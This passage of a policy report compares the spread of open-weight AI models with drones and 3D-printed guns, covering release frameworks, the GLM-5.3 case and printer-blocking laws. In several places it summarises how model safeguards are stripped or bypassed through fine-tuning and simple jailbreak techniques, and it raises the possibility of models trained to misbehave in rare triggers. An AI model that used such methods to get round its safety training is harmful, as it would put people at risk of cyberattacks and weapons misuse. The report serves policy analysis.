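Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. First, open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Second, closed developers don't always release their best models. This can give defenders more time than the estimate suggests, since a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can warn people before its release.

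Researchers disagree on whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI estimated the lag in hacking ability at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. Epoch's average lag for general ability rose slightly, from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging all models by one set of benchmarks, because open and closed models both approach full marks on older tests, which makes the gap seem to vanish. Extrapolating such trends is also risky. Dborin predicted in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that an open model would reach the frontier on that date, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days that day.

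### One capability from restricted to open

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. One example is automated hacking in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

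Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models. Barry's estimate also suggests that GLM-5.3 did not match Mythos Preview, which had not yet appeared in early 2026, six or seven months before August. But an open model can cross the threshold of being useful to criminals without matching the first model to cross it. The buffer for that threshold was about four months. Finding 10,000 flaws in that time is impressive, but the flaws also have to be repaired.

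### How long people take to use what they can get

Armed groups could buy capable drones for years before attacks became common. Using open-source records, Håvard Haugstvedt counted 1,122 armed drone attacks by non-state groups between 2006 and 2023, all but 13 of them after 2016. The yearly count has varied widely since then, with 252 attacks in 2017, 35 in 2018 and 265 in 2023.

The attacks of 2017 came mainly from Islamic State's defence of Mosul and Raqqa, and it lost both cities that year. Drones were no harder to buy in 2018. The number of attacks depended more on who was fighting than on how easy drones were to buy, and a forecast that extended the trend from either 2017 or 2018 would have been badly wrong.

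The count also has large gaps. Over 91 per cent of the attacks were in the Middle East and North Africa, which leaves about 98 for the rest of the world in 18 years. ACLED counted more than that by Myanmar's resistance in January 2024 alone, after months of heavy use. Haugstvedt's sources must have missed much of that war, unless he counted by very different rules. An attack can involve one drone or dozens, so neither count measures how many drones armed groups used.

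Printed guns spread slowly at first and then quickly. Schaufelbühl and colleagues collected 186 cases, with fewer than ten a year until 2020 and a sharp rise from 2021. Police in 20 US cities recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to figures from Everytown for Gun Safety, a group that campaigns for gun control, reported in Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*. At that rate the number doubles about every 14 months, although printed guns were still a small share of all guns recovered.

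Some of the increase in both counts may come from better detection. Schaufelbühl and colleagues say that police published more reports on printed guns from 2021, which drew more media attention. The researchers searched the open web, mainly in four European languages, and found no cases in Africa, so their map partly reflects where police and journalists write about such guns. Everytown's figures avoid some of these problems because they come from police departments, but they leave out guns that never reached a crime scene and printed guns that officers failed to recognise. Buybacks can also distort the numbers. One American claimed to have earned $21,000 in gift cards by handing in printed guns and parts made from about $50 of material.

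UNIDIR counts at least 52 incidents of extremist engagement with printed weapons between January 2017 and August 2025, an average of one every two months. "Engagement" covers much more than attacks, so the figure reflects interest better than violence. It is also a minimum, because it omits extremists who print guns undetected. UNIDIR still considers printed weapons peripheral to the illicit arms trade.

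Several factors probably explain the eight years between the first printed pistol and the surge in cases. Reliable designs came only around 2020, along with better instructions and new websites for sharing them. Files were available from the start, but the early ones didn't produce a gun that many criminals would want. For an AI model, too, the date that matters is when it becomes more useful to attackers than the tools they already have.

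Attackers also tend to take the easiest route. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center told NPR that printed guns have mattered less where ordinary guns are easy to get, and that they are spreading fastest where gun laws are strictest. New York City police recovered 33 printed guns in 2023 and 123 in 2024. A national average is therefore a poor forecast for any one city, and tightening the supply of ordinary guns can speed up the adoption of printed ones.

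Some writers expect a similar delay with AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that AI will double the effectiveness of bioterrorism before multiplying it a thousandfold, and that governments will react strongly to the first small attack. It argues that most bioterrorists are bad at it, since the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. But the essay concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody might try while an attack would still be small. That objection seems strong, because a quiet year in bioterrorism is normal and provides almost no information, whereas hacking happens daily, so a rise in its effectiveness will show up in damage reports.

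### Preventing access or using the delay

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists permanently. Toner describes their plan as having three parts: tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that people could misuse, and building safeguards into the models. The case for it is that many people would attempt mass attacks if they could, that society can't reliably stop them, and that even one successful attack might kill thousands or millions.

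Toner accepts those premises but rejects the conclusion. Because the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling, an indefinite ban would have to cover more and more people and ordinary computers, restricting freedom further, and would still fail. Toner is equally critical of supporters of open models who stop there, because the danger remains even if a ban is unworkable. Toner proposes assuming that a ban will fail and using the adaptation buffer to build defences. Toner would lengthen the buffer by keeping the newest models private for a while and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner.

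The formula gives Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang some support. If nobody released or leaked a dangerous model, a poor attacker might wait four to eight years instead of a few months. But that delay requires every developer to hold back. Suppose ten developers could build the model and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of publishing it in a given year. The chance that none of them publishes it that year is 35 per cent. With 20 developers it is 12 per cent, and falling costs keep adding developers. Tracking chips can slow that growth but can't undo a release.

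Another argument for restriction is that defenders with the newest models can always beat attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this will work in some cases, but sees it as one way to use the buffer, not as a reason to aim for permanent control. The two camps may also disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, explicitly say that the restriction should last.

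Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. If several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, Toner wrote, "I don't particularly like our chances." New techniques could also make already public models much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer. Toner wrote of open models following after "months or years", and the 2026 measurements are all at the short end of that range.

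Whether a few months is enough depends on the harm. A software company can repair a known flaw in days or weeks, so even a short lead over attackers is useful. Defences against biological weapons take longest to build, since new vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment can take years. Each extra month of delay is worth more for these weapons, so the case for restricting access is strongest for them.

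## Deciding whether to release an AI model's weights

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so release is the last point at which one actor can withhold the capability from everyone else. Every later measure depends on many parties acting, including the sites that host models and the firms that repair software flaws.

### What the developer gives up and what others gain

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to repair the model for everyone, as well as to monitor its use, ban accounts and recall it. A company can fix a closed model for all users by updating it on its own servers. When a developer corrects an open model, each user decides whether to install the new version, and products built on the old one keep its flaws, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*. Safeguards can also weaken by accident.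 The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but not anyone who has a copy or knows someone who does. A developer can also bypass such sites. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from a US Commerce Department agency, gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

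In return, outsiders gain a good deal from the release. Researchers can check the developer's claims about the model and study its inner workings, which some kinds of safety research require. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines and keep its records there. Communities can adapt the model to their own language when the big companies neglect it. Security teams can use it to look for flaws in their own systems without depending on a foreign supplier. Newcomers can build on a model that another developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

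A developer can allow inspection without publishing the weights by privately giving access to a limited number of qualified people. Local use and competition require the weights to be widely available.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

Before release, the developer has to find out how the model could help someone cause harm. Ordinary safety tests can be badly misleading. If a model refuses 99 out of 100 requests for help with an attack, the score mostly measures its refusal training, which a user who has the weights can remove. The framework therefore recommends that developers remove the safeguards from a copy, train it further for harmful tasks and test what it can do. It also cites evidence that the gap between models with and without safeguards widens as models get larger, so ordinary tests are most misleading for the most capable models.

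OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of open models, in August 2025, after postponing the release in July for more safety testing. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that the company trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions and concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than other existing models, open or closed. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI said the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

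OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is fairly reassuring, because few attackers could train a model as well as the company that built it. But OpenAI could only try the methods it knew in 2025, and the weights will still be available when better methods exist. OpenAI also chose the thresholds and judged the results without outside oversight. Since the release, people have published hundreds of versions of the model with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI assumed they would in its test.

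### Comparing it with what people already have

The next step is to estimate the release's marginal risk, an idea that shaped early American policy. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a review of open models. NTIA carried it out and received 332 public comments. In July 2024 NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence to say either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, partly by tracking how far open models lagged behind closed ones.

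NTIA acknowledged that, under this approach, evidence that would justify restricting a model might appear only after someone had built or released it. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

Marginal risk also depends on which models the new one is compared with. Suppose a new open model completes 11 of 20 simulated attacks, the best closed model completes 12 and the best existing open model completes four. The release seems to add nothing compared with the closed model, but it nearly triples the number of completed attacks compared with the open one. The second comparison is closer to what an attacker would gain, because the company running the closed model can detect misuse and ban the user. It overstates the gain somewhat, since some attackers get past a closed model's safeguards. OpenAI based its conclusion about gpt-oss on comparisons with both kinds of model, so the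 conclusion is weaker than if the company had used only models that were equally easy to misuse.

Under the framework, how much scrutiny a release needs depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One that matches them should go through standard tests, and a much weaker one needs only light checks.

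### Choosing how much access to give

Developers have several options between secrecy and publication:

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private model | Nothing directly | Release it later |
| Website or programming interface | Use the model | Monitor use, ban users, update or withdraw the model |
| Research sandbox | Experiment without holding the weights | The same, and choose who enters |
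| Download for approved users | Study and alter the weights on their own machines | Choose recipients and set security rules |
| Open download | Anything, including removing safeguards and sharing the result | Publish warnings and corrected versions |

A staged release starts near the top of this table and moves down as the developer learns more. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tying each step to demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open under their plan. A model that exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved users. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

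Letting approved users download the weights is the weakest part of this plan. A sandbox keeps the weights on the developer's computers, but a download gives the user a copy, and a single leak makes the weights public. Downloads therefore suit models whose publication would be regrettable but not catastrophic.

NTIA and *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, disagree most about the burden of proof. NTIA would allow open release until evidence justified a restriction, while *Beyond the Binary* would allow it only with credible evidence that the developer can control the risks. There is usually little evidence before a release, so the two rules usually give opposite answers. NTIA's rule makes sense for a model whose worst plausible misuse is fraud or spam, because society can recover from a mistake. The stricter rule is better for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because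 one mistake could do enormous harm and nobody could reverse the release.

Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods, so that companies don't judge themselves. They concede that these institutes have different priorities. For example, Singapore's appears to concentrate on how people apply AI, while Britain's focuses on the most advanced models.

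### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The most detailed procedure for making this decision comes partly from a company that has to make it. Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.3, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026. It asks a developer to consider four dimensions:

- Deployment environment is where and under what conditions people will run the model, including the local rules and oversight.
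- Threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger harm, such as an attacker, a careless operator or a fault in the model.
- Enabling capability is what the model can do to make a particular harm possible, once someone has removed its safeguards.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A release crosses the threshold when the risk it creates, which depends on the first three factors, exceeds the risk a society can absorb, which depends on the fourth. The framework has no formula for this and relies on a judgement of all four together. An open model crosses the threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one, because more people can misuse it and nobody can supervise them.

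The judgement places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages or restricts access. In the red zone, it suspends the release. Yellow lines are early-warning levels at which a developer should strengthen its precautions, and red lines mark unacceptable outcomes.

Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at programming. (All the figures are invented.) The company's testers remove the model's safeguards, and the altered model completes nine of 20 simulated break-ins, enough to cross a yellow line for hacking. The best open model completes five. On biology, the altered model is no more useful than a search engine.

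The company starts with the deployment environment, where it assumes there will be no oversight because people will run the model in every country, including some with no relevant law. Few individuals own a server that can run the model, and most people couldn't remove the model's safeguards. But a professional team could remove them and publish the result, so the threat source includes anybody who can rent a server. The enabling capability is therefore the result without safeguards, nine break-ins out of 20, even if the version with safeguards achieves none.

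The last factor is resilience. Large software firms could repair the flaws the model finds within weeks, but hospitals and small water companies run old software and might take a year. The company decides that this is too much risk for the slower organizations to absorb, so it puts the model in the yellow zone. It gives software firms and hospital security teams access first, and lets everyone else use the model through a monitored interface. After six months it repeats the assessment. If the hospitals have repaired their systems, the same weights might belong in the green zone. If the tests had shown that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the company would have suspended the release.

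The example shows that the framework's fourth dimension, the resilience of "the receiving society", is hard to apply, because published weights reach every society at once. A model that is tolerable in a country with good cyber defences may be ruinous in one without them. A cautious developer would judge by the least prepared country and publish very little, while a developer eager to publish could apply the same framework to its home country and reach a different answer.

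The framework also leaves out the risk of people losing control of an AI system, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release increases it. This keeps the framework manageable, but a developer worried about this risk will need to assess it separately.

### GLM-5.3 as a test of staged release

The framework's main example of staged release is Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the company explained the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through an interface, and Z.AI published the weights on 28 August. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes two additional weeks of safety evaluation. The licence requires a security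 review only for organisations that have more than $10 billion in annual turnover and want to offer the model as a service.

By Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws than two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but worse than both at turning flaws into attacks. In September the American government assessed it as the most capable open model for hacking. In October the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

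The extra work on safety seems to have achieved little. Fasano and colleagues got past the published model's safeguards with simple techniques that failed against their own company's protected models. Better safeguards would have stopped some casual misuse, but a skilled user could still have removed them.

The two weeks may have helped the security partners who saw the model early, depending on how many flaws they could find and repair. The delay was much less useful to anyone who needs months to update a system. Staging a release postpones the risk, and reduces it only if defenders use the delay or a bad test result can stop the next stage. Z.AI found an unexpected dangerous ability and published the model two weeks later, so it is hard to tell what result would have stopped the release. Z.AI also co-wrote the framework, so it was presenting its own release as an example for others.

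### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training only teaches a model to withhold what it knows. A developer can instead filter hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such text.

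According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, filtering prevented this kind of tampering about ten times more effectively than safeguards added after training. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The advantage makes sense because anyone who wants the model to have the missing knowledge must supply it, and someone who already has a good collection of such material gains less from the model.

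Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, has been less successful. The framework cites research showing that unlearning tends to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, and that a little further training can bring it back.

Filtering has limits too. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a prompt or lets it look up, so the method works best for knowledge that is hard to find. Researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities. Removing too much could damage useful skills in neighbouring fields such as vaccine research, and a test on unrelated tasks such as history wouldn't detect that. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also far smaller than the leading open ones.

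Hacking is probably the hardest case, since attacking software takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. Z.AI said that GLM-5.3's hacking ability was emergent and had developed faster than the company expected. If that ability comes from general programming skill, deleting hacking manuals from the training data won't prevent it.

Another approach is to train selected abilities into separate modules and leave the dangerous modules out of the published version. This would let a developer keep a complete model for trusted users, but researchers have shown the approach works only at small scale. With either method, the developer has to plan for release before training starts, because once the model is finished, the developer can only choose who gets access.

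### Small increases that add up

Releases that each pass the marginal-risk test can still add up to a dangerous increase in risk. Suppose the test allows any release that makes attackers no more than 10 per cent more effective than they are with the best model already available. Eight successive releases at that limit would make attackers 2.1 times as effective as they were before the first (1.1 to the power of eight). If a new leading model were released every 100 days, this would take a little over two years.

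Each release becomes the standard for judging the next. One reckless developer can loosen the rule for everybody, because a model that would have been unacceptable adds almost no risk once a rival has published a similar one. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can build up in this way. The framework calls for developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold.

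Developers could make their checks firmer by comparing each new model not only with the previous one but also with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do at the start of 2026. The first comparison shows what this release adds, and the second shows how much attackers' abilities have grown since the baseline date. But if a dangerous ability is already widely available, refusing to release another model with the same ability gives up the model's benefits and protects hardly anyone. The second comparison is therefore more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on defences than to a developer whose model is similar to many already released.

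### When a rival releases anyway

A company that withholds a model's weights gains only the time until someone else releases an equivalent model, and that time gets shorter as more developers become able to release one. Withholding weights is therefore most useful when very few developers have the capability, usually just after the first one achieves it.

Developers' safety practices differ widely enough to be a problem. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Özcan and colleagues also compare Anthropic's closed Opus 4 with an updated version of DeepSeek's open R1. Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the updated R1 outscored it on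 general benchmarks. This suggests that R1 may have been equally dangerous but doesn't prove it, because general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons.

The prospect of a rival's release isn't a good reason to publish a model's weights at once. A company that waits three months unnecessarily loses three months of benefits, but it can't undo a reckless release. A rival might also find a problem in its own model and hold back. The case for waiting is weakest when a close equivalent is already public, and strongest when defenders have a specific use for the time. Agreements among developers could make restraint more worthwhile, because each could expect the others to wait too.

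### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Gomes argues that restricting open models could make the world less safe. People who can't get one legally may instead use unauthorised tools in secret, become more dependent on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers beyond the reach of Western regulators. In each case, authorities would see less of what people do with AI. Much of the world also lacks an easy alternative, since the United States and China together have almost as many cloud regions with AI processors (49) as all other countries combined (52).

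The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. The case shows that people evade export controls, but not how many others the controls stopped, or that total risk rose. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that their staff were using forbidden public AI tools. Those tools were already available to anybody, whereas if a government restricts weights that nobody has yet published, people have no public copy to turn to.

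The objection that people would switch to another model is a strong one against banning a model when equally capable ones are already available. It is a weak objection to withholding the first model with a dangerous ability, because people have no equivalent to download. Someone might still steal the weights or imitate the model, but either takes more effort than a download.

Gomes also points out that closed models are vulnerable to the same kind of tampering. Many companies let customers train a closed model further, and in one experiment researchers broke the safety training of both an open and a closed model with as few as ten examples. For the closed model, this cost less than 20 cents. But the company behind a closed model can check what customers upload, close the accounts of those who misuse the service, or stop offering it. Although the shared vulnerability is a good reason to regulate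 these services, it doesn't make publishing a model's weights as safe as keeping them private.

The best part of the argument is its distinction between restricting models while offering an alternative and restricting them without one. If a government wants developers to withhold the most dangerous models, it can offer low-cost, supervised access to them, so fewer people have a reason to look elsewhere. Gomes ultimately prefers open models running on chips with built-in safeguards, but that approach would need new hardware and international agreement, while supervised access can use existing data centres.

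### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models with Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones. Americans bought both because they were cheap and good, and the government acted only once they were in wide use. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace network equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE.

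Much of the evidence on American firms' use of Chinese models comes from the firms themselves. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Both could download the weights, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use such models.

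The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, and starting an American programme to develop open models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported that a bill advancing in Congress in September also aimed to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

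The chairs have a reasonable case on sensitive systems. A developer could have trained its model to behave badly in rare circumstances that ordinary tests miss, and a power company has more to lose from that than a travel site. The chairs' comparison with Huawei is less convincing on dependence. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but the old model would keep working in the meantime. China could withhold future versions, but it can't disconnect a copy on an American server the way SpaceX can disconnect a Starlink terminal. Running the models in the United States also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledge.

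In August, before the report came out, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) in China's state-owned Global Times quoted experts who called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the chairs also found that no American open model offers the performance customers want at the same price, which supports the point about cost. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, defended the report, telling Smalley that companies would always neglect security to save money up front.

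The proposed bans would do little about deliberate misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee points to break-ins at several South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule for American contractors wouldn't have affected that attacker. Replacing Chinese open models with equally capable American ones wouldn't help either, because an attacker can download those too. For each new model, an American programme would face the same decision that Z.AI faced with GLM-5.3.

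## Banning designs and blocking them inside machines

The developer of an AI model can still decide not to publish it, but withholding designs for printed guns is mostly no longer possible because the files have circulated online since 2013. Governments can punish people for holding or sharing the files, or require printers to block them.

### Making the files illegal

UNIDIR lists Australia, Canada, Jamaica, North Macedonia and Singapore among the countries that have criminalised design files for printed weapons. The laws differ mainly in whether prosecutors must prove what someone meant to do with a file. In the Australian state of New South Wales, the Firearms Act makes possession itself an offence, with exceptions for licensed gun makers and some others, and the maximum sentence is 14 years. Singapore's Guns, Explosives and Weapons Control Act of 2021 also bans unauthorised possession.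 Canada amended its Criminal Code in December 2023 to create a narrower offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. It covers people who hold a file intending to make or traffic guns, and people who share one knowing that somebody intends to use it for that purpose.

A ban on possession is easier to enforce, because police who find a design file on a suspect's phone can make an arrest before anyone prints a gun. But the ban also covers journalists, researchers and curious teenagers unless it exempts them. Canada's intent test excludes most of these people, but prosecutors have to establish intent from messages, purchases or half-finished parts.

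The UK had proposed a similar law by June 2026, according to UNIDIR, and in February the European Commission proposed common definitions and penalties for EU countries. Each country would have to set a maximum sentence of at least two years for illegally creating, acquiring, possessing or sharing a blueprint. That maximum would rise to at least five years for possessing illegal guns, components or ammunition, and at least eight for making or trafficking them. These rules apply only to maximum sentences, so a judge could still impose a fine or a few months in prison for a blueprint crime if national law allowed it.

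New South Wales has had its offence since 2015, yet UNIDIR counts Australia among the regions where production of printed guns has increased significantly since 2020. Production might have grown faster without the law, but the law didn't stop people from getting the files. Such bans have more effect on publishers who can be identified and located, as a long legal fight in the United States shows.

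### The American dispute over code as speech

American states that ban gun files must account for the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The main test case involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, which published the files for the Liberator pistol. In 2013 the State Department ordered the company to take them down under arms-export rules. The company sued in 2015, and the government settled in 2018. The dispute then moved to the states, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026).

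In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it kept publishing gun files for the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and for some months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November New Jersey made it a crime to send anyone in the state who isn't a licensed gun maker a file that could program a printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed resumed publishing online in 2020, but it now screens visitors and turns away people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. The law therefore changed how the company distributes its files, though a New Jersey resident can still get them from a friend in another state.

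The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged New Jersey in court. The argument over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey took years. In 2023 a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the case but invited the company to explain what its files expressed. The company chose to rely on its original complaint.

On 12 February 2026 the federal Third Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for the court that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use for expression. The complaint had lumped together plain-text notes on assembly, PDF documents and files ready to print, and gave the court too little information to tell whether the company's code was covered.

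The ruling leaves open the possibility that the First Amendment covers some gun files, so a publisher with a more specific complaint could get a different result. Even if a file counts as speech, a state may regulate it if the state has strong enough reasons.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) reviews the different approaches earlier courts took. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that source code, the text programmers write, is protected. In 2001 the Second Circuit asked whether a program was communicating with a person or with a computer. More recently, in a case about California's rules, a federal court in Florida followed the Third Circuit and found too little evidence that a defendant's gun code was expressive.

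Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when there are further signs of expression. New Jersey first waived its right to respond, but the Court then requested a response, which the state filed on 25 November 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). The Court hasn't yet decided whether to hear the case.

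The answer may also matter for open-weight models. Computers run a model's weights and hardly anybody reads them, so the Third Circuit's test would probably make it easier to defend a ban on publishing them. But researchers also exchange weights to study them, and a court might see that as expression.

States have acted without waiting for the Supreme Court. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* reports that in 2026 New Jersey, which already banned distributing the files, also banned unlicensed people from possessing them. Washington's governor signed a law in March that prohibits making certain guns and machine-gun conversion devices with 3D printers or computer-controlled mills and also targets the files. Fabbaloo's *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing* reports that Washington lawmakers had also proposed requiring blocking software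 in every printer sold. New York was the first state to enact such a requirement.

### How a printer would recognise a gun part

Before printing, a program called a slicer divides the shape in a design file into horizontal layers and turns them into instructions for the machine. The printer's built-in software, its firmware, then carries out the instructions. Blocking adds a check somewhere along this path:

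1. A state agency or a company builds a library of known gun designs. New York's law allows the state to include scans of guns that police have seized.
2. A user submits a design for printing.
3. Detection software compares the design with the library. One method measures shapes, dimensions and other structural features, so that it can recognise a modified copy as well as an exact one.
4. If the design is too similar to something in the library, the software refuses the job. Otherwise the printer starts.
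5. Whoever keeps the library adds new designs, and the detection software receives an update.

A June 2026 draft of California's bill described two places for the check. A manufacturer could put it in the slicer and build a printer that accepts jobs only from that slicer, which would stop people from using independent software. Or the manufacturer could put the check in the firmware, which would have to examine movement instructions from any program. The draft also allowed other designs that work with open-source software, if they were equally hard to defeat.

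Opponents doubt that a cheap printer has the computing power to block banned designs itself. A coalition of technology and civil-rights groups, quoted in the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), argues that every print job would have to pass through the manufacturer's online service. The manufacturer could then see what all its customers make, including medical devices and protest equipment.

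### New York's and California's laws

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's law on 27 May 2026 as part of the budget, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives officials 90 days from the law's effective date to convene a working group of experts, which then has a year to recommend standards. The state has nine more months to issue rules, and the ban on selling printers without blocking begins a year after that. If everyone takes all the time allowed, the process lasts three years and ends in 2029. But if the working group finds that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue any rules until the group finds that it is.

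California's AB 2047 began as a stricter bill. The June draft would have ended sales of printers without blocking software on 1 December 2029, created a state list of approved models and made it a crime to disable the software in order to make guns. The final text has none of these provisions (CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026).

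The final law depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards. From July 2027 at the latest, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking guns. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue its own requirements. The sales ban follows a year later. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

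| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether blocking is feasible | A state working group | The Department of Justice, on the basis of an ASTM standard |
| When the sales ban starts | One year after the state issues rules | One year after the state issues requirements |
| If blocking isn't feasible | No rules until the working group decides that it is | No sales ban |
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled mills | 3D printers |
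| Buyers or uses exempted | Licensed gunsmiths, with the attorney general's approval | Printers used only for film and theatre props, plus any exceptions the department adds |

California's ban may never take effect. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that ASTM will never issue a standard because reliable detection is impossible, and concludes that the law is effectively powerless. This is too confident, because the Public Safety Committee's staff had heard in June that ASTM planned to publish a standard a few months before September 2028. On that schedule, California's requirements would be due around mid-2030 and the sales ban a year later. But the staff found no existing performance standard for this kind of software, and a published standard would still have to show that blocking works.

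Both laws let people keep printers they already own, but read literally, they would stop a hobbyist from selling an old one to a neighbour once the bans begin. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) describes existing machines as exempt, which is right only for owners who keep them. The June draft of California's law exempted private sales of older printers, but the final text doesn't, though the department could add an exception. New York's ban also applies to any person who sells or delivers a printer without blocking, whatever the machine's age (New York State Senate, *Three-dimensional printers*, 2026).

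### False alarms

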